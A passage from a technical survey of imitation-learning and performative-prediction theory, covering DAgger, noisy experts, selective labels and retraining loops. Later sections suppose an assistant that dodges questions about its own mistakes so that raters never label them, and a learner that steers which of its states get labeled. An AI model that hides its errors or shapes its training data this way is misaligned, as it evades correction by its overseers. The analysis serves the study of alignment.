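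The earlier three-state example illustrates the difference. It is similar to the one Ross and Bagnell used in 2010 to show that the quadratic bound is tight. The clone scores 99 percent but earns no reward, because it always gets the first step wrong. Since every demonstration includes the first step, a learner that could represent the expert would reject this clone after a single demonstration.

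The proof works with whole episodes from the start.

1. Let $\rho$ be the chance that the clone and the expert disagree at least once during an episode.
2. If they never disagree, they earn the same reward. If they do, the clone loses at most $R$. So the shortfall is at most $R\rho$.
3. It makes no difference to $\rho$ which of the two is in control. Until their first disagreement they take the same actions and pass through the same states. The proof can therefore switch from the learner's states to the expert's without picking up a factor of $H$.
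4. The probability of a whole episode $\tau$ under a policy $\pi$ is
$$P^\pi(\tau)=P(s_1)\prod_{h=1}^{H}\pi(a_h\mid s_h)\,P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h).$$
Only the $\pi$ terms depend on the policy. Minimizing the log loss therefore selects the policy under which the demonstrated episodes were most probable, which is maximum likelihood estimation applied to whole episodes.
5. A standard theorem about maximum likelihood says that the clone's distribution over episodes is then within about $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ of the expert's in squared Hellinger distance, a measure of the gap between two distributions. Since $\rho$ is at most four times that distance, the bound follows.

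A clone trained to minimize the number of wrong steps instead of log loss has a similar guarantee if it makes no errors on the demonstrations, but even a small remaining error rate can bring back the factor of $H$.

### What corrections can't add

Foster and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For any $n$ and $H$, they construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies on which every method, interactive or not, has an expected shortfall of at least a constant times $H/n$. The recovery cost in this task is only 1, so it should be ideal for DAgger.

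Suppose one episode in $n$ starts in a rare state and stays there until the end. A set of $n$ demonstrations misses that state about 37 percent of the time. So do $n$ episodes of DAgger, because the learner can't choose where an episode starts. A learner that has never seen the state has to guess, and if it guesses wrong, it loses $H$ steps of reward.

The theorem shows that no interactive method beats cloning for every set of policies, but corrections can still do better for particular sets. If the learner uses a separate policy for each step, as in forward training, $\log|\Pi|$ grows with $H$ and cloning's shortfall becomes quadratic in $H$ again. A version of DAgger with log loss then does better, with $\mu$ in place of $R$. Foster and colleagues note that nearly all practical systems share parameters across steps, so this exception matters little in practice.

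In another exception, corrections fail to separate policies that fit the demonstrations equally well. Foster and colleagues add a state to their hard task in which the expert's action reveals which of the two policies it follows. The expert never visits that state, so demonstrations are no more useful than before, and DAgger doesn't help because its policies never visit it either. A learner that deliberately goes there can identify the expert's policy within a few episodes. In this example, labeling the learner's own states helps only if the learner seeks out states where the candidate policies disagree.

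When the expert acts randomly, the worst-case shortfall shrinks with $1/\sqrt n$ instead of $1/n$, so reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as many demonstrations instead of ten times as many. Interaction doesn't improve this rate in general.

In experiments, Foster and colleagues varied the horizon from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, where a simulated figure learns to walk, and in the Atari game Beamrider. They scaled rewards so that the expert's average stayed fixed. As the horizon grew, the clone's shortfall hardly changed in Walker2d and fell slightly in Beamrider. It grew in a task where a small transformer had to close brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer sequences requiring a more complex policy. The realizability assumption held by design in these experiments because every clone had the same network architecture as its expert, but it isn't guaranteed when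 people demonstrate tasks to robots.

### Paying by the label

Counting episodes hides a difference in labor. A demonstration of 1,000 steps and 1,000 corrections on a learner's episode both count as one episode, although the corrections probably take the expert longer. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labeled states instead. Let $C\ge1$ be the price of one correction relative to one step of a demonstration. Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks for one label per episode:

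1. Run the current policy for an episode.
2. Pick one of the visited states at random.
3. Ask the expert what to do there.
4. Update the policy at once, and start again.

If the learner can represent a consistent expert and has $B$ candidate policies, then after $N$ corrections its shortfall is at most about

$$\frac{\mu H\log B}{N}.$$

The same money buys $CN$ steps of demonstration, or $CN/H$ episodes. Putting that number into Foster and colleagues' theorem gives a shortfall for cloning of about

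$$\frac{RH\log B}{CN}.$$

Dividing the second expression by the first gives $R/(C\mu)$, so corrections have the better guarantee when $C$ is well below $R/\mu$.

Suppose $R=100$, $\mu=5$, $H=100$, $B=1{,}000$ and $N=10{,}000$, so that $R/\mu=20$. Ignoring constants and the failure probability, STAGGER's shortfall is about 0.35 out of 100. Cloning's is about 6.9 if a correction costs the same as a demonstrated step ($C=1$), and it falls to 1.4 at $C=5$. The two are equal at $C=20$, and at $C=40$ cloning's shortfall is half of STAGGER's. The condition requires $C$ to be "well below" $R/\mu$ because both expressions are upper bounds with constants left out, so 20 is not an exact break-even point.

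Counting labels rather than episodes favors corrections because the labels on neighboring states in a demonstration are often redundant. In the extreme case, the state never changes during an episode, so an expert who labels 100 steps gives the same label 100 times. One label from each of 100 episodes can then be far more informative than 100 labels from one episode. Li and Zhang point out that the hard task in Foster and colleagues' lower bound is of this kind, so the two results are compatible. Cloning and corrections need the same number of episodes, but corrections need fewer labels.

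However, STAGGER has to run an entire episode for each label, and the theory ignores the effort of running the learner. That is reasonable in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to perform 10,000 episodes to collect the 10,000 labels in the example.

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER on four walking and running tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with episodes of 1,000 steps and neural networks as experts. When corrections and demonstrations cost the same, STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks while using half as many labels, though the gains were smaller for the Ant and Hopper robots. On the Walker task, the results suggest corrections would still be worth buying at three times the price of demonstrations.

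A learner that starts with corrections alone can waste most of them. Li and Zhang illustrate this with another cliff example. The expert drives along the edge, where any wrong action sends the car over for good. Occasionally the car drifts onto a safe slope, where a wrong action takes it to a rest area, and it stays stuck there unless the policy has learned the way out. The expert never enters the rest area, so a clone that ends up there has no example to follow. STAGGER instead wastes many of its labels at the bottom of the cliff, where no action helps, because its early policies soon drive off the edge.

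Their hybrid method, WARM-STAGGER, first discards every policy that contradicts the demonstrations and then asks for corrections. The demonstrations teach the learner to stay on the edge, and a few corrections teach it to leave the rest area. In a task with $S$ states, the method can match the expert with roughly $S/H$ demonstrations and a fixed number of corrections. Using only demonstrations, or only corrections, can leave a shortfall proportional to $H$, even with on the order of $S$ demonstrations or $HS$ corrections. In a simulation with 1,000 slope states, the clone still did poorly after seeing 80 percent of them. A hybrid learner that began with 800 demonstrated steps did much better than either method alone with the same total annotation budget.

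### An expert who slips

So far the expert never makes a mistake. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, study an expert who means to follow a good policy $\pi^*$ but slips with probability $\eta$ at each step:

$$\pi^*_\eta=(1-\eta)\,\pi^*+\eta\,\nu.$$

The distribution $\nu$ describes what the expert does when it slips. The learner sees only the noisy actions but aims to perform as well as $\pi^*$ without the slips. Sriraman and colleagues start with the easiest case, in which the learner knows both $\eta$ and $\nu$.

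Even then, demonstrations can be a very poor source of data. If $\pi^*$ and the learner's candidate policies are deterministic, the bound on the squared Hellinger distance between the clone's episodes and those of the clean expert is, up to a constant,

$$(1+\eta)(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}\,\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With $\eta=0.05$, the factor $(1-\eta)^{-(H+2)}$ is about 187 for a task of 100 steps and about 31,600 for a task of 200, so doubling the length multiplies the demonstrations needed for the same guarantee by about 169. The lower bound grows at the same exponential rate, but its factor is $\eta(1-\eta)^{-(H+1)}$, which is about 8.9 at 100 steps and 1,500 at 200, again up to a constant. The number of demonstrations needed therefore does grow exponentially, but the size of the factor at 100 steps is uncertain by about 20 times. When slips are rare relative to the length of the task,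 the factor stays close to 1. With one slip in 1,000 steps and $H=100$, the upper bound's factor is only 1.11.

These numbers reflect how few demonstrations contain no slips. At a 5 percent slip rate, about one 100-step demonstration in 169 is free of slips, and about one 200-step demonstration in 28,500. In the worst kind of task, a slip takes the expert to a state where its later actions give no information about the intended path, so only the slip-free demonstrations show how to finish.

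When the learner acts and the expert only gives advice, an expert's slip has much smaller consequences. If the expert gives a wrong answer at step 40, nobody carries out the wrong action. The learner continues on its own path, and the expert's answer at step 41 is as reliable as the one at step 1. Asking the expert several times in the same state then reveals which answer the expert intended.

Sriraman and colleagues prove a version of this argument. When they measure the learner's error on its own path, they can convert it into a distance from the clean expert with a factor of $(1+\eta)/(1-\eta)^2$, up to a constant. This factor is about 1.16 for $\eta=0.05$ and does not depend on the horizon. For arbitrary experts, the number of episodes their algorithm, NAIL, requires grows with $H^2$. For deterministic experts, a variant requires no more episodes as the horizon grows, and it works without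 the values of $\eta$ or $\nu$.

That variant does require that slips in each state not be too frequent or too concentrated on one wrong action. If the slip rate is at most $\alpha$ and no single action receives more than a share $\rho$ of the slips, the condition is $\alpha(1+\rho)<1$, which ensures that the right action is the expert's most common answer in every state. An expert who misunderstands a traffic rule and always gives the same wrong answer at a certain junction breaks the condition, and more labels at that junction only reinforce the mistake.

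One of their experiments trains a small transformer to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out each running total. The noisy teacher replaces a total with a random digit 20 percent of the time, and after its first wrong total, all later totals are random. Only about 0.3 percent of its demonstrations have no errors. With a clean teacher, the transformer learned faster by cloning than by any interactive method. With the noisy teacher, it learned nothing by cloning over a million demonstrations, but it reached perfect accuracy with two practical versions of NAIL.

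Ordinary on-policy distillation also failed with the noisy teacher, even though it trains on the student's own text. It samples the student's tokens, so the student sometimes writes a wrong total by chance, and in this experiment the teacher's advice becomes random after any wrong total. The NAIL versions have the student write its most likely token instead, which keeps the teacher's advice useful.

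On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Sriraman and colleagues used a teacher with 1 billion parameters to train a student with 270 million. They made the teacher noisy by sampling at temperature 4, which dropped its accuracy from 60 percent to zero. Cloning and ordinary on-policy distillation from this teacher also produced students with zero accuracy, while the NAIL versions improved on the student's original 9 percent.

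Both kinds of noise are harsher than most human error. A person who adds a number wrongly may notice and fix it, and a driver who drifts steers back. These corrections provide examples of recovery, which clean demonstrations lack. The addition task shows signs of this benefit too, since a little noise made cloning learn faster at some intermediate settings. Sriraman and colleagues suggest that the noise exposed the student to unusual states, much as Pomerleau's shifted images did for ALVINN.

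### An expert the learner cannot copy

With the clean teacher on GSM8K, every interactive method beat cloning by a wide margin, the reverse of the result for clean addition. Sriraman and colleagues think the student was probably too small to represent the teacher's policy, a case in which cloning has a weaker theoretical guarantee. If the best available policy still disagrees with the expert on a share $\epsilon$ of the expert's states, Foster and colleagues' analysis allows a loss of order $RH\epsilon$ even with unlimited demonstrations, so the guarantee again depends on the horizon $H$.

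Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) show in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that, with interaction, it is enough for a learner to represent the expert's value function $Q(s,a)$ instead of the expert's policy. This is the quantity behind the recovery cost, here measured as the expected reward when the expert takes over after action $a$.

A value function can be much simpler than a policy. For example, a driver might choose between two equally good lanes by the color of the nearest billboard. Copying the driver's policy requires a model of how billboards affect lane choice, but the value function does not need to depend on billboards because both lanes are equally good. Viano and colleagues construct a family of tasks with irrelevant details like this. Any set of policies that covers all the experts in the family must be exponentially large, but one two-dimensional set of value functions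 is enough for all of them.

Their algorithm, OVI, learns one step of the task at a time and never sees a reward:

1. Use the policies already learned for the earlier steps to reach step $h$, and ask the expert for an action in each state reached.
2. Among the candidate value functions, find the one that rates the expert's actions most highly relative to the learner's.
3. Shift the learner's probabilities toward the actions that this function rates highly.
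4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, average the resulting policies, and move on to step $h+1$.

If no candidate value function assigns much higher values to the expert's actions than to the learner's, then neither does the true value function, because it is one of the candidates. The learner's expected reward must then be close to the expert's. The number of expert labels needed depends on the logarithm of the number of candidate value functions, not on the size of the policy set. It also grows with $H^5$ and with the inverse fourth power of the allowed shortfall, so halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many labels. A variant reduces this factor from 16 to 4 but still needs many episodes of the learner's own behavior.

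Demonstrations can't replace interaction in a family of two-step tasks that Viano and colleagues describe. Each task has only two candidate value functions, one of which is correct, yet any method that learns from demonstrations alone needs a number of them proportional to the number of states. In the billboard example, a learner that knows only the values rates both lanes equally and may choose the one the driver avoided. It then reaches a stretch of road that appears in no demonstration, where it may not know which candidate value function is right. In a three-state version, learners that choose actions purely from estimated values can fall short of the expert by a fixed amount even with unlimited demonstrations. Asking the expert once in the unfamiliar state would show which candidate is correct.

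The experiments used four simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The expert was a network with two layers of 64 units, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Each method got either 10 demonstrations or 10 rounds of corrections. Cloning and DAgger did well at 64 units but got worse as the learner shrank, while OVI performed well even with 2 units per layer. Corrections didn't prevent DAgger's decline because it still trains the learner to copy the expert's actions. Viano and colleagues haven't tested OVI on language models.

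They also compared DAgger and OVI in an artificial task with a huge number of equally good policies. OVI reached the expert's reward much faster than DAgger. DAgger's behavior gradually became more like the expert's, but OVI's stayed as different as it was at the start. A learner can therefore match the expert's reward without acting like the expert, even in its training environment. These theorems don't cover how such a learner would act in an unfamiliar situation, so they leave open whether corrections change its values.

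### Which assumptions fit people

| Assumption | Winner | Size of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| The learner can represent a consistent expert, uses one policy for all steps and pays per episode | Neither, in general | None in the worst case, apart from constants |
| As above, but with a separate policy for each step | Corrections | About $R/\mu$ |
| The learner pays per labeled state | Corrections if $C$ is well below $R/\mu$, demonstrations if it is well above | About $R/(C\mu)$, or 20 for $R=100$, $\mu=5$, $C=1$ |
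| The expert slips at random, and a slip can spoil the rest of a demonstration | Corrections | Exponential in $H$ for demonstrations, at most polynomial for corrections; for $\eta=0.05$, the demonstration bound grows by a factor of 187 at $H=100$ and 31,600 at $H=200$ |
| The learner can represent the expert's value function but not the policy | Corrections, if the learner uses values | Demonstrations grow with the number of states, corrections with the logarithm of the number of value functions |

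The row on paying per labeled state is the closest to ordinary human labeling, since people are paid by the hour or by the label. The price $C$ is hard to determine. Judging a single frame from someone else's drive may take much longer than driving through it, while a short takeover from behind the wheel may cost less per state than separate questions would. A project would have to measure $C$ before using the formula to decide what to buy.

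The noisy row only partly fits people. They do slip, but they often recover, and many of their errors are habits or misunderstandings that a majority vote won't remove. The theorem also assumes that the expert is as reliable in the learner's states as in its own, which is doubtful when, for example, a person has to give advice during a skid.

The last row describes a common situation, because people know and notice things that a small model can't represent. Its result helps only if the model can represent the value of the actions. In the example of the cyclist behind the parked truck, the model can represent neither the policy nor the value function, because the value of braking depends on something the camera can't see.

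The conditions in the first row are the least realistic for human demonstrators. The learner's candidate policies must include the human's own, and the human must always do the same thing in the same state. These conditions better fit one neural network copying another of the same design, which is how Foster and colleagues tested the result.

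## Theory of retraining on data that the learner's behavior selects

Developers usually release a version of a learner, collect data on its behavior, and train the next version on those data. If experts correct mistakes wherever they appear, each round should bring the learner closer to the expert. But the learner's behavior also affects which data are collected, so it can reach a point where all the new data are consistent with its current policy even though a much better one exists.

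Suppose a learner chooses between two options in every round. Option A succeeds 50 percent of the time and option B 80 percent. The learner estimates both rates from its own record and always picks the option with the higher estimate, a rule theorists call *greedy*. If B happens to succeed in only three of its first ten tries, its estimate is 30 percent, and the learner picks A. Each retraining then adds results only for A, whose estimate settles at 50 percent, while B's stays at 30. The learner's predictions about A are accurate, but it permanently loses an average of 0.3 successes per round, or 300 over a thousand rounds.

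The chance that B succeeds only three times in ten is less than one in a thousand. The trap is much more likely with less initial data. If the learner tries each option once, there is a 10 percent chance that A succeeds and B fails. B's estimate is then zero, while A's always stays above zero because A has succeeded once.

Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, worked out when a greedy learner can get stuck like this. The cause is a *decoy*, an alternative set of success rates that the learner can't rule out in advance, in which the inferior option has its true success rate but is the best option. Here the decoy is "A 50 percent, B 30 percent". If a decoy exists, then for some initial data the learner has a positive chance of choosing the inferior option forever. If none exists, its total loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. For example,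 there is no decoy if the learner knows that the two rates add up to 130 percent, because it can work out B's rate from A's. Slivkins and colleagues found decoys in almost all instances of several standard problems, though in some of these problems, sufficiently varied circumstances can keep a greedy learner from getting stuck. Their result also covers tasks with many steps.

A DAgger correction would get this learner out of the trap immediately, because an expert who knows about B can write "choose B" in a state where the learner chose A. The trap arises only when labels record just what followed the learner's own choice. DAgger has a similar gap in later states. If the learner takes the wrong road at a fork, the correction gives the right turn but doesn't show how to drive on the other road.

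### Stable models and optimal models

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) developed a general theory of such loops. A prediction is *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For example, if a bank charges a customer a high interest rate because it expects them to default, the rate makes default more likely.

Let $\theta$ be a model's parameters and $\ell(z;\theta)$ its loss on a data point $z$. The *distribution map* $D(\theta)$ gives the distribution of data that arises once the model is in use. The *performative risk* is the model's average loss on those data,

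$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

and the *performatively optimal* model is the one with the lowest performative risk. A model $\theta_{PS}$ is *performatively stable* if

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}[\ell(z;\theta)],$$

which means that retraining on the data it induces returns the same model. The data in this formula stay fixed while $\theta$ varies. A stable model therefore beats other models on its own data, but another model could still do better on the data that it would induce.

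Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal models with biased coins, which we use here with our own numbers. There are two types of coin, mirror images of each other. The model predicts heads with probability $0.5+\theta$ for the first type, and the true probability is $0.7+0.2\theta$, so a bolder prediction makes the coin more biased. Retraining from $\theta=0$ gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and so on, approaching 0.25. The model with $\theta=0.25$ is stable because it predicts 75 percent heads for the first type, and 75 percent of those tosses are heads. The optimal model has $\theta=1/3$. It predicts 83 percent heads when the true rate is 77 percent, but its mean squared error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because its exaggerated predictions make the coins easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this effect steering in their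 survey, also titled *Performative Prediction*.

The greedy learner stuck on A is stable too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where nothing we hear challenges our beliefs. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that one model's data are enough to check whether it is stable, but checking whether it is optimal requires comparing all models, each on the data it induces. If retraining no longer changes the model, the developer has therefore confirmed only that it is stable.

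Retraining does not always settle down. Whether it does depends on three quantities:

- The *sensitivity* $\varepsilon$ is the most the data can shift when the parameters change by one unit. The measure of shift is the earth mover's distance, which counts how much probability has to move and how far.
- The *smoothness* constant $\beta$ is the most the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or a data point move by one unit.
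- The *strong convexity* constant $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the bowl-shaped loss.

These letters have nothing to do with the error rate, mixing share and regret in the DAgger theorems. Take two models a distance $d$ apart. Their data differ by at most $\varepsilon d$, so the slopes of their average losses differ by at most $\beta\varepsilon d$. In a bowl with curvature $\gamma$, a change of that size moves the lowest point by at most $\varepsilon\beta d/\gamma$. If the ratio

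$$r=\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}$$

is below 1, every retraining shrinks the distance by at least that factor, and the process converges to a single stable model. With $r=0.5$, ten rounds cut the distance to about a thousandth.

Perdomo and colleagues show that convergence can fail if any of the assumptions is missing. In one example, a model predicts a single number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. The prediction then alternates between 0 and 1 forever as the model is retrained. They also prove that when the loss is strongly convex and can't change too abruptly with the data, every stable model lies within a distance proportional to $\varepsilon/\gamma$ of the optimal one.

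The theorem doesn't cover the A/B learner. When its two estimates are nearly equal, a tiny change switches all its data from one option to the other, so its sensitivity has no limit. While it uses only A, its loss is flat in the estimate for B. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks either, since their losses aren't convex.

A model's performance on its own sample can also be a poor guide to its performance on other people. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) prove bounds on the gap between the two, which get looser as more of the sample reacts to the model. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted and everyone else does the opposite. They illustrate one bound with German records of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs, treating the 1,816 whose data changed within 14 days as having reacted to a model's predictions. The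 loss on the wider population could exceed the loss on the sample by up to 0.30, and those 1,816 people, 3 percent of the sample, accounted for 0.29 of that. For comparison, predicting 50 percent for everyone gives a loss of 0.69.

### Correct advice, worse policies

DAgger is also a form of repeated retraining, but it assumes that the expert's answer in a given state never changes, so only the mix of states changes. In performative prediction the answers may change too, as when a customer becomes more likely to default because the interest rate is higher. Human labelers might likewise get used to a robot's way of driving and stop objecting to it. DAgger also keeps the data from all earlier rounds, while the retraining that Perdomo and colleagues analyze uses only data from the latest round.

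The final policy may still be poor even if the expert's answers stay fixed and the learner keeps its earlier data. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, studied AggreVaTe, which includes DAgger as a special case, and found a two-step task in which every round makes the policy worse. The learner chooses one number $x$ as its action at both steps. The first step has zero loss and leads to the state $10x$. The loss at the second step is the squared difference between the learner's action and the state. The expert always correctly advises matching the state.

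1. The learner starts with $x=1$ and reaches state 10. The advice there is 10, so the next policy is $x=10$.
2. That policy reaches state 100. The best fit to the advice so far is the average of 10 and 100, so the next policy is $x=55$.
3. That policy reaches state 550. The average of 10, 100 and 550 is 220.

The cost rises from 81 to about 3.9 million, although the learner could have made it zero by choosing $x=0$. If disagreement at the first step also counts, as it would in DAgger, the sequence grows more slowly (1, 5, 15, 35) but still diverges.

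This is compatible with DAgger's guarantee that the sequence contains a good policy, because the guarantee holds only if some single policy does well on all the collected states, and no single number matches 10, 100 and 550. A developer who kept the best policy in the sequence would keep the first one.

Cheng and Boots show that the outcome depends on a ratio much like $r$: how much the slope of the training loss changes when the data-collecting policy changes, divided by the curvature of that loss. In the example, this ratio equals the multiplier, 10. The last policy converges if the ratio is below 1 and can diverge if it is above 1. Keeping all the old data slows convergence. With a ratio of 0.5, the part of the error due to changing states is roughly inversely proportional to the number of rounds, whereas retraining on only the latest data would at least halve the distance to the stable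 model every round.

### Labels only for accepted cases

Sometimes a model's decision determines whether a label exists. In the example from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a judge must release a defendant on bail for the court to learn whether the defendant would fail to appear. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that this also complicates testing, because the evaluation data come from the decision system that people want to improve.

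*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) combines this problem with performative prediction. A lender sees every applicant's features, accepts those whose score reaches a threshold, and learns only whether the accepted ones repay. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the obvious procedure, retraining on accepted applicants, can end as far from the stable model as the range of parameters allows, even if the model doesn't influence anyone's behavior.

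In their example, 90 percent of applicants belong to group $-1$ and 10 percent to group $+1$, and all of them would repay. The model has one parameter, $\theta$, between 0 and some maximum. A positive $\theta$ raises the predicted chance of repayment for group $+1$ and lowers it equally for group $-1$. With complete labels, the best choice is $\theta=0$, which predicts 50 percent for everyone. But a model with any positive $\theta$, however small, rejects everyone in group $-1$. The lender then gets labels only from group $+1$, all of whom repay, so retraining pushes $\theta$ to its maximum. If the maximum is 5, the model gives group $-1$ a 0.7 percent chance of repaying, and the lender never collects the data that would correct this estimate. A lender who starts at exactly $\theta=0$ accepts everyone and stays there.

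*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* discusses why standard corrections for unrepresentative samples often fail here. They typically give more weight to underrepresented cases, which doesn't help if a group has no labeled cases. As a partial remedy, the paper adds data based on cases where experts decide consistently.

Valdrighi and colleagues instead assume a range for each rejected applicant's chance of repaying and minimize a pessimistic loss based on that range. The range is narrower when similar applicants have received loans. They prove that this keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable one. In a lending simulation with 100,000 applicants per round and 400 rounds, their method came closer than the alternatives to a model trained with every label. A method that reuses data from earlier rounds performed almost identically to training on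 accepted applicants only, presumably because the earlier rounds were missing the same people.

The pessimistic method requires a value for how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. In the simulation, an error of up to 50 percent in this value hardly affected the loss. But with a fixed threshold, the value can't be determined from accepted applicants alone. Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small group of applicants accepted at random.

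### Dispositions that keep themselves out of the data

Labels can't correct an error in a state the learner never reaches, and if the error is part of the reason the learner avoids that state, more rounds of training won't help.

Suppose a chat assistant changes the subject whenever a user asks about one of its earlier mistakes, and raters find this polite enough. It then never has to account for a mistake, so no label shows whether it would admit the mistake or hide it. If a later product forces it to answer, its response will reveal a value that on-policy labels may not have changed, however many rounds there were.

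The disposition is protected from correction only as long as labelers accept or overlook the avoidance itself. A rater who marks down the change of subject pushes the next version into the conversation it used to avoid, where raters can label its responses.

Fixed demonstrations have gaps too, but the expert's habits determine where they are, and the learner can't widen them. With retraining, the gaps are in the states the policy doesn't reach, so they can coincide with the policy's own faults. The theorems don't establish how often this happens in practice.

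### What it costs to look elsewhere

The most direct remedy is exploration, which means sometimes acting against one's current estimates. If the A/B learner tried B in one round out of ten, B's estimate would pass 50 percent after about seven more tries, or 70 rounds, and the learner would lose about 19 successes in that time. Afterward, trying A in one round out of ten would lose 0.03 successes per round. If the learner explored in one round out of a hundred instead, it would need about 700 rounds and lose about 210 successes before B's estimate passed 50 percent, but would then lose only 0.003 per round. The learner's data can't show in advance which rate is better, because B might really be as bad as it looks.

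Slivkins and colleagues note that today's users bear the risk of exploration while future users get most of the benefit. Random exploration also rarely takes the learner far from its usual path. If reaching a state requires ten unusual actions and the learner takes each with a probability of 5 percent, it will get there about once in ten trillion attempts.

Cheng and Boots prove that keeping old demonstrations in the training data can make an unstable sequence converge if the demonstrations have enough weight. When Cheng and Boots's ratio is 2, the demonstrations must count for more than the learner's own data, and the bound on the final error roughly doubles. Letting the expert take over at random steps can also stabilize training, but at the same ratio, with 100 steps per episode, their guarantee requires the expert to be in control more than 99.3 percent of the time. Both methods keep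 the policy near what the expert did, but neither provides labels for states that the expert also avoided.

A developer can also put the learner into a chosen state, for example by setting up a simulator or writing the beginning of a conversation, and have an expert label what it does. This works even for states far from those the learner reaches on its own. But someone has to think of the state first, and a staged version may differ from the real one in ways that matter. The equivalent in lending is to give loans to some people the model would reject, some of whom may default.

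### If every mistake is cheap

These remedies may be unnecessary when mistakes do little damage. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that if no small number of decisions matters much, it is enough to keep training the system on the situations it encounters, provided the training objective is good. The system may behave badly for a while when new situations appear, but retraining fixes this before the damage adds up. He presents the low-stakes case as an easier part of the alignment problem to solve first, and does not claim that it describes the real world.

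The formal version closely resembles the DAgger proof. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected value of giving output $y$ at time $t$ and having the system behave well from then on. The stakes $\rho$ are the largest possible difference in $U_t$ between two outputs. This is essentially the recovery cost under another name, with a well-behaved system in place of the expert. The total shortfall again splits into a sum of one-step differences. If the loss is convex, a standard result about online learning limits that sum to the order of

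$$\rho k\sqrt{T},$$

where $T$ is the number of decisions and $k$ is the delay before new data affect the model. With $k=100$ and a million decisions, this is 10 percent of the maximum possible loss $\rho T$, and with a hundred million decisions it is 1 percent, leaving out constants. Christiano acknowledges that neural networks lack convexity but expects a similar result to hold for them.

The A/B learner shows that keeping each mistake small does not by itself keep the total loss small. Each wrong choice loses only 0.3, yet the total after 10,000 rounds is 3,000, while $\rho\sqrt{T}$ is 30. This is consistent with Christiano's argument, because he assumes that the system sometimes acts randomly, and the greedy learner never does. But it shows that exploration is essential to the argument.

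With exploration included, the argument is a good reply to the worry about hidden dispositions. A bad disposition does no direct harm in a state that never occurs. If the state occurs later, the first few errors do little harm, and people then label them. This reply holds only if the stakes are also low in the new state, and past experience may not show whether they are. A research note titled *low vs high stakes alignment* describes a disaster with 100 preconditions, each harmless unless all the others are met. The first 99 steps do no harm if the system behaves well afterward, but the last one causes the entire loss. By Christiano's definition, the stakes were high all along, although anyone who estimated $\rho$ from the first 99 steps would have put it near zero.

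The other major assumption is that the training signal measures $U_t$ correctly. Christiano points out that even if big changes happen slowly, things could get worse "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people don't understand. If raters can't recognize a harmful step, they may label it as good, and retraining will then make such steps more common.

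## Theory of a learner that steers which states are labeled

The biased coins showed that a model can lower its loss by changing the data instead of predicting them better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects with a short identity. Let $\phi$ be the model now in use and $\theta$ a model that could replace it. Write $\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))$ for the average loss of $\theta$ on the data that arise while $\phi$ is in use. The performative risk of $\theta$, its loss on the data it induces itself, is then

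$$PR(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\theta))-\mathrm{Risk}(\theta,D(\phi))}_{\text{steering}}.$$

The learning term measures how well $\theta$ fits the existing data. The steering term is the change in $\theta$'s loss when its own data replace the existing data, and is negative if the new data are easier for $\theta$. The identity holds for any two models because the same quantity is both added and subtracted.

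Suppose the optimal coin model, $\theta=1/3$, replaces the stable one, $\phi=0.25$. On the existing tosses, the new model's squared error is 0.194, higher than the stable model's 0.188. Its exaggerated predictions then make the coins more biased, which lowers its error by 0.011 to 0.183.

The car near the cliff is a more extreme case. The policy that stayed on the road disagreed with the expert on 5 percent of its steps, while the policy that drove off the cliff disagreed on only 1 percent. Suppose the safer policy is in use, and the other policy would head for the edge from anywhere on the road. The other policy would then be wrong in every state the safer policy reaches, so its learning term is 1. Its total is the 0.01 disagreement on its own steps, so its steering term is −0.99.

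Fitting a policy to data already collected lowers only the learning term, so it would never select the policy that drives off the cliff. But a developer who runs both policies and keeps the one with less measured error compares the totals. Reinforcement learning also responds to the total, because it strengthens behavior according to the score that follows it.

A learner can influence which of its states people label by asking for labels, by drifting, or by planning. To ask, it must estimate its own uncertainty and have a person who responds. Drifting requires only that its behavior varies somewhat and that the training rule favors the variants with fewer bad labels. To plan, it must predict how its actions affect later labels and have an objective for which those labels matter. Drifting and planning can leave identical gaps in the data, so we can't tell from the gaps alone which one caused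 them.

### Asking for labels

The robot-learning survey *Physical AI* (2026) illustrates robots' requests for help with *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), in which a robot asks for help in states that are novel or risky. To measure novelty, the system trains several policies on different random samples of the expert's data and checks how much their actions differ. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete the task. The risk measure covers familiar states that leave little room for error, such as moving a spoon close to someone's mouth. The supervisor chooses how often to be available, say on 1 percent of steps, and the system sets the novelty and risk thresholds so that 1 percent of the states the robot has visited exceed each one.

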